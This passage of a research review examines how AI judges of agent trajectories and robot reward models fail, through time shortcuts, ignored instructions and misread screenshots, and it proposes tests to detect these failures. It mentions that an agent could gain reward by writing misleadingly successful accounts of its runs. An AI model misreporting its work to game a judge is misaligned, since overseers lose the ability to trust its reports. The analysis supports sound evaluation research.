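These studies measure how often trajectory judges are wrong and show that the form of the evidence matters a great deal. None of them shows that judges go wrong because they follow the agent's account and neglect the screenshots. There is reason to suspect this, since many of the judges in MM-JudgeBias barely lowered their scores when a black image replaced the picture. But a trajectory judge can also fail because the screenshots are too small, because it never opened the right one, or because it misunderstood what the user wanted. In AgentHorizon, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a correct recording because of the folder in which a program had stored some files, which was an error about what should count as success and perhaps also about the evidence.

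Why the judge makes mistakes matters for training. If the agent's account of a run sways the judge, the agent can earn reward by writing more convincing accounts. A judge that only misreads small text gives a noisy reward, but one that doesn't favour any particular way of describing a run. Picking the best of 64 answers with a biased reward model was sometimes worse than not picking at all, and reinforcement learning optimises against the reward much harder than that.

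A removal test could tell these apart. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) has a suitable design, in which one version of the judge can't see the agent's reasoning or code and another can't inspect the screens or files. The test would be most informative on runs where the agent's account doesn't match the screen, because an accurate account leads to the right verdict whether or not the judge looks at the screen.

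Suppose a tester collects 200 failed runs in which the agent reported success. If the judge rejects 150 of them from the screenshots alone but only 80 when it also has the agent's account, the account is overriding evidence that the judge can read. If it rejects 85 from the screenshots alone and 80 with the account, the account does little harm and the judge has trouble reading the screenshots. The tester would also need successful runs in which the agent reported failure, because otherwise a judge that only becomes stricter without the account would look like one that reads the screenshots well.

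The conditions of a removal test should run side by side, because a judge's decisions can change between runs. *trajectory-judge* (2026) reran a judge on the same input about two months later, and it repeated only 289 of its 400 decisions. For some kinds of fault, the share it caught changed by as much as 54 points. The paper also varied the judge's input and its instructions separately. The judge had to see every step to catch faults that left the final reply unchanged, while an instruction to check each step mattered only for two kinds of fault, wrong tools and invented arguments. A removal test that changes the prompt along with the input would mix up these effects.

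A swap test would measure the balance between the two sources more precisely. It needs pairs of tasks like AgentHorizon's, but with agents carrying them out so that every run comes with an account. The tester combines the screens from each run with the account from each run and keeps the instruction fixed. If the instruction asks for a triangle, a judge's average probability of accepting the run might look like this (the numbers are invented):

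| | Account describes a triangle | Account describes a pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Screens show a triangle | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Screens show a pentagon | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Changing the screens moves the probability by 0.2, and changing the account moves it by 0.5. The account's share of the total effect is 0.5/0.7, or 71%, calculated the same way as Ma and Lin's Shortcut Index. That share should be close to zero, because only the screens show which shape the agent drew. The action log has to stay with the screens, since typed text in the log could reveal the mismatch. As with the park bench, the tester should also ask the judge directly which shape is on the screen.

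Nobody seems to have published results from such a test on trajectory judges. If a judge names the shape correctly but follows the agent's account anyway, the developer can withhold the account, which lowers accuracy only slightly on the phone tasks. Withholding it also removes the agent's direct reward for making the account sound more successful. If the judge gets the shape wrong, it needs larger screenshots or a tool for zooming in, and withholding the account could make its verdicts worse.

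## Judging robots from video and instructions

A robot arm doesn't write an account of its work, so its evaluator has much less text to rely on than a judge of screen agents. A robot reward model usually receives a video of a run and a one-sentence instruction. It returns either a verdict on success or an estimate of progress from 0 to 100%, often for every frame. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), developers want progress estimates because success is rare in long tasks and a final verdict doesn't show which actions helped.

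The instruction is the same for good and bad attempts at a task, so its wording doesn't show which attempt is better. The evaluator may still ignore the instruction, or ignore what happens in the video.

### Time as a shortcut

Labelling every frame by hand is expensive, so developers often take successful demonstrations and assume that progress is steady. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, label frame $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ frames as

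$$p_t=\frac{t}{T}$$

Frame 30 of 100 therefore gets a label of 30%, whatever the task. On such data, a model with access to each frame's relative position in the video can predict every label without using the instruction or the robot's actions.

Suppose that a robot has 10 seconds to put a cup on a shelf, and it stalls at second 4 with the cup in its gripper:

| Second | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
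|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based score | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Correct score | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If reinforcement learning rewards increases in progress, the time-based score gives the robot 60 points for standing still, the same as for a successful run.

Value-order correlation (VOC), a common metric, would not detect this fault because it measures how closely the scores follow the order of the frames. In this example, the time-based score has a VOC of 1.00, while the correct score has a VOC of only 0.83.

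Time is not the only possible shortcut. An evaluator might follow the video but ignore the instruction, or check that the instruction fits the scene but not whether the robot is getting anywhere. These are the final scores that idealised evaluators would give:

| Evaluator | Finished run, right instruction | Finished run, wrong instruction | Stalled run, right instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks only time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
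| Ignores the instruction | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Checks the scene, then tracks time | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Uses both inputs properly | 100% | 0% | 40% |

An evaluator that can't see whether the gripper is holding the cup might also give the stalled run 100%, so a tester should ask it directly where the cup is.

### High scores for failed runs

Liang and colleagues trained one version of their model only to predict progress on successful runs. It had a VOC of 0.93 on successful runs from robots and scenes outside its training data. They also tested how well its final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The model scored 0.31, so it ordered only about 66% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. Successful runs ended 8 points higher than failed ones on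 average.

In *Yuheng*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,101 runs with human-checked progress labels for every frame. 60% of the runs failed or only partly succeeded. The first two columns below give the share of frame pairs from the same run that each model ordered correctly. The last column gives the share of runs for which the model's final score fell in the correct third of the scale.

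| Model | Frame order, successful runs | Frame order, other runs | Final score in the right third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer-4B | 80.1 | 63.2 | 54.6 |
| Flora Rewarder | 79.1 | 60.5 | 56.7 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 81.5 | 66.7 | 80.9 |
| Yuheng-27B | 80.9 | 69.4 | 78.7 |

All four models did worse on unsuccessful runs, so these runs are probably harder for any model to score. Robometer and Flora were also much worse at judging how a run ended. In one run, the robot lifted a fork and then dropped it outside the target box. The correct score fell from 70% to 0%. Yuheng's score fell from 68% to 3%, while Robometer's kept rising, to 71%.

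The comparison somewhat favours Yuheng. Its training labels came from the same annotation procedure as the benchmark's. Yuheng and GPT-6-Astra also received reference frames from a successful run, while Robometer and Flora received only the instruction and the video because they don't accept reference frames.

Yuheng compares one new frame with several reference frames, each marked with a progress value $p_i$. It assigns the new frame a probability $\pi_i$ of matching each reference and outputs the average:

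$$\hat p=\sum_i \pi_i\,p_i$$

If it gives a probability of 0.3 to the frame marked 25% and 0.7 to the frame marked 70%, the score is 56.5%.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version on elapsed-time labels. At 27 billion parameters, it placed the final score in the right third on 50.6% of runs, compared with 78.7% for the version trained on labels of actual progress. Its average error was 24.6 points, versus 9.8.

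They attribute this to a time shortcut, but Yuheng scores each frame separately, with no information about how long the run has lasted, so it can't have been tracking time directly. The version with time labels may have learned which scenes usually come late in a successful video, such as a gripper above a box, without checking whether the gripper held anything. That version also trained only on successful runs, whereas the other version saw failures too. The experiment shows that time labels on successful runs make a poor training set, but it doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the missing failures.

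### Testing whether the instruction matters

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an evaluator ignores the instruction. The method needs no robot-specific training. The researchers show a general-purpose model part of a run, along with a statement that the video completes the instruction, and use the log-probability of the answer "True" as the score. Repeating this for longer and longer parts of the run gives a progress curve.

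On 150 successful runs, the average log-probability was −1.68 with the correct instruction (a typical probability of 19%) and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks (0.6%). In another test, videos of 20 tasks were scored against all 20 instructions and the results were normalised. The correct pairs received 42% of the total weight, compared with 15% for Robometer and 5% by chance.

Chen and colleagues rightly conclude from these tests that time alone does not explain their scores, because a model that tracked only time would give the same score with every instruction. But an evaluator that checks whether the named objects are in the video and then tracks time would also pass, because many of the wrong instructions name objects that aren't there. Wrong instructions that name only objects in the video would be a harder test.

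Another of their results suggests that frame order does matter. On successful runs, Qwen3-VL-8B had a VOC of 0.94 with their method and 0.32 with GVL, an older method that removes order information by shuffling the frames before asking the model to estimate progress. However, GVL also makes the model write out percentages, which small models do badly, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of order alone.

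Evidence on failed runs is mixed. A variant of TOPReward designed to detect success ranked a successful run above a failed one 94% of the time. But Liang and colleagues measured a Kendall's tau of only 0.13 for the basic method on their benchmark, which also includes partly successful runs.

### Describing the run before scoring it

General-purpose models sometimes report progress when a robot has made none. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot on "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a program that scored each frame by how much its pixels had changed since the previous frame, so any movement earned credit, whether it folded or unfolded the shirt. The researchers call this confirmation bias and blame training on human feedback, which they think makes models less likely to challenge a user's assumptions.

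Their remedy separates describing from scoring:

1. The model lists the objects in the scene, whether or not they matter for the task.
2. It describes the run frame by frame, with the list but without the instruction.
3. In a separate call, it receives the instruction and the description but not the video. It writes down what the scene would look like if the task were complete, then scores each frame against that.

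BIRCH similarly has a judge write a reference before comparing answers. Memmel and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, again using Kendall's tau:

| Description written without the instruction | No success criterion | Success criterion written first |
|---|---|---|
| No separate description | 0.486 | 0.561 |
| Description without the object list | 0.343 | 0.457 |
| Description with the object list | 0.546 | 0.626 |

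Writing down what success looks like improved results in every row. Hiding the instruction made results worse unless the model had the object list, because without either, its descriptions left out relevant objects. The instruction may bias the description, but it also tells the model what to look for.

The full method also follows time less closely than a direct prompt does. On the paper's own benchmark of 54 runs, the method had a VOC of 0.91, against 0.96 for the direct prompt, but did better on Kendall's tau by 0.23. The gains were generally smaller with stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that newer models need the method less.

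They then used the scores to train a robot to put fruit in a bowl. At first, the robot kept grabbing an ice cream cone instead of a banana and succeeded 10% of the time. TOPReward gave high scores for both objects, and after training with it, the robot succeeded 5% of the time. Training with D&A raised the success rate to 100% in about 90 minutes. TOPReward may have ignored the word "fruit", or its model may have misidentified the cone. It also used a smaller model than D&A did, so D&A's procedure may not explain the whole difference.

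### Making both inputs matter

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem in the training data. Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers create lower-scoring examples by keeping the video and changing the instruction, which they call counterfactual relabelling. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets the top score of 5 with its original instruction. With "place pepper in the shelf", it counts as partial progress because the robot did move the pepper, and with "clean the pot on the stove", it gets 1. Since the video is the same in all three cases, the model can't predict the score without using the instruction.

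Language models write the new instructions from a detailed description of the video, and another model rejects unsuitable ones. Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short while keeping the instruction, to create examples of partial progress. They tested the effect of both techniques on a 4-billion-parameter model. The figures are average errors on the five-point scale:

| Training data | Whole benchmark | Real robot attempts only |
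|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The techniques helped a lot on the whole benchmark but not on real attempts, which include natural failures. The benchmark's other failures came from the same techniques, although people checked them. All three models also trained on real attempts with human scores, which may have left little room to improve on such attempts. The table shows that the model learned to recognise mismatched instructions and unfinished runs, but it doesn't show that this helps the model recognise a failed grasp.

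Shortened videos also don't remove the time shortcut. If a video stops 40% of the way through a successful run, it is 40% as long, so a model that can tell its length can still predict progress from time. The changed instructions could introduce a new shortcut if a language model's phrasing differs from the originals. Lee and colleagues correct the spelling and grammar of the originals, which removes one obvious difference. Testing the reward model on instructions alone would show whether other differences remain.

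An 8-billion-parameter version provided a useful reward for training real robots. Training with it raised success at moving a toy monkey from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% using human rewards, and success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90%. But when Liang and colleagues trained a robot with the smaller version, that version often gave the highest score to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object.

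Robometer adds comparisons between two videos. The model receives one instruction and learns which video fulfils it better, using three kinds of pair:

- A success and a failure at the same task. The failure needs no progress label, only the fact that it is worse.
- Videos of two different tasks, with the instruction from one of them. The other video's progress label is zero. Every instruction is correct for some video, so its phrasing can't reveal the answer.
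- A successful run and the same run with part of it played backwards, so that progress falls as time passes.

Liang and colleagues also give the model eight frames from every video, so that it can't use length as a sign of quality. The comparisons improved the ranking of outcomes far more than VOC:

| Training | VOC | Kendall's tau | Average lead of successes over failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 8 points |
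| Comparisons added, no real failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 24 points |
| Comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 32 points |

Most of the improvement came before the model was trained on any real failures. This supports the data explanation, since most of the information in the successful videos was available all along and the new training made it useful. But the comparisons also changed the loss, so the data can't explain all of the improvement.

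### Mistakes followed by recovery

A reversed video is an imperfect substitute for a mistake, because a dropped bottle doesn't move like one in a reversed video of a robot picking it up. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, recorded 3,156 runs of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles and marked the frames where something went wrong. They point out that VOC can penalise a model for correctly lowering its score after a mistake, so they measure how well the model's scores agree with progress labels that decrease during mistakes.

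The REMORA model keeps a memory of earlier frames and predicts a probability for each level of progress. If several levels seem plausible, it chooses the one closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this gave an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 6.0 when the same model used the median of its predictions. SARM, an earlier method, had an error of 3.5 and ordered the frames slightly better.

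These averages are weak evidence of how well a model recognises mistakes. Only 26 of the 316 test runs contain one, and mistakes take up about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle recordings. The labels can also understate setbacks, since they never fall faster than progress had been rising. If progress was rising by 10 points per second and the robot drops the bottle for one second, the label falls by at most 10 points, even if the robot has to start again. Every run ends in success, so the benchmark can't test whether a model recognises a mistake that the robot never fixes.

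### Overseeing a physical robot

An evaluator that bases its score on elapsed time would not notice when a robot stalls or undoes its work. One that ignores the instruction would accept a task done well on the wrong object. Comparisons and relabelled instructions help with these faults, but they can't supply evidence that the camera didn't record.

In one of Memmel and colleagues' tasks, the robot has to press the enter key, and the only sign of success is a small change on a screen. Robometer gave a successful press and a near miss almost the same score. This looks more like a perceptual error than neglect, and a closer view would probably help more than different training pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest, but do not test, wrist cameras and touch and force sensors for delicate assembly. A force sensor could show whether the gripper is holding something, and a scale could show whether the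 robot has poured the right amount of coffee. Each added sensor would be another channel the evaluator might neglect, so it would need its own swap test.

Memory matters too, because a single frame may not show how much of the task is done. Zhang and colleagues note that picking up the first of several objects can look just like picking up the second. Yuheng has this limitation, and its developers acknowledge that it may confuse opening with closing when the frames look alike. More cameras wouldn't solve this unless the evaluator also kept track of what had already happened.

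D&A describes a whole run at once and took 24 to 58 seconds per run with the models its developers timed, so it can filter training data but can't stop a robot from dropping something. Yuheng can score frames as they arrive. Both kinds of score can miss damage that the instruction doesn't mention, so a robot could put the cup on the shelf, knock over a vase and still receive 100% for the task.

Robometer is also only modestly accurate at detecting failures. Liang and colleagues tested it on 30 successful and 70 failed runs and report an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. If F1 treats failures as the class to detect, labeling every run a failure would score about 0.82 on these runs. A developer would need to know how often the evaluator misses failures and how often it raises false alarms, preferably with separate counts for drops and stalls.

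No published study appears to test the same robot reward model with stalled videos, swapped instructions and direct questions. Without all three tests, it is hard to tell whether a model gave a failed run a high score because it tracked time, ignored the instruction or misread the scene.
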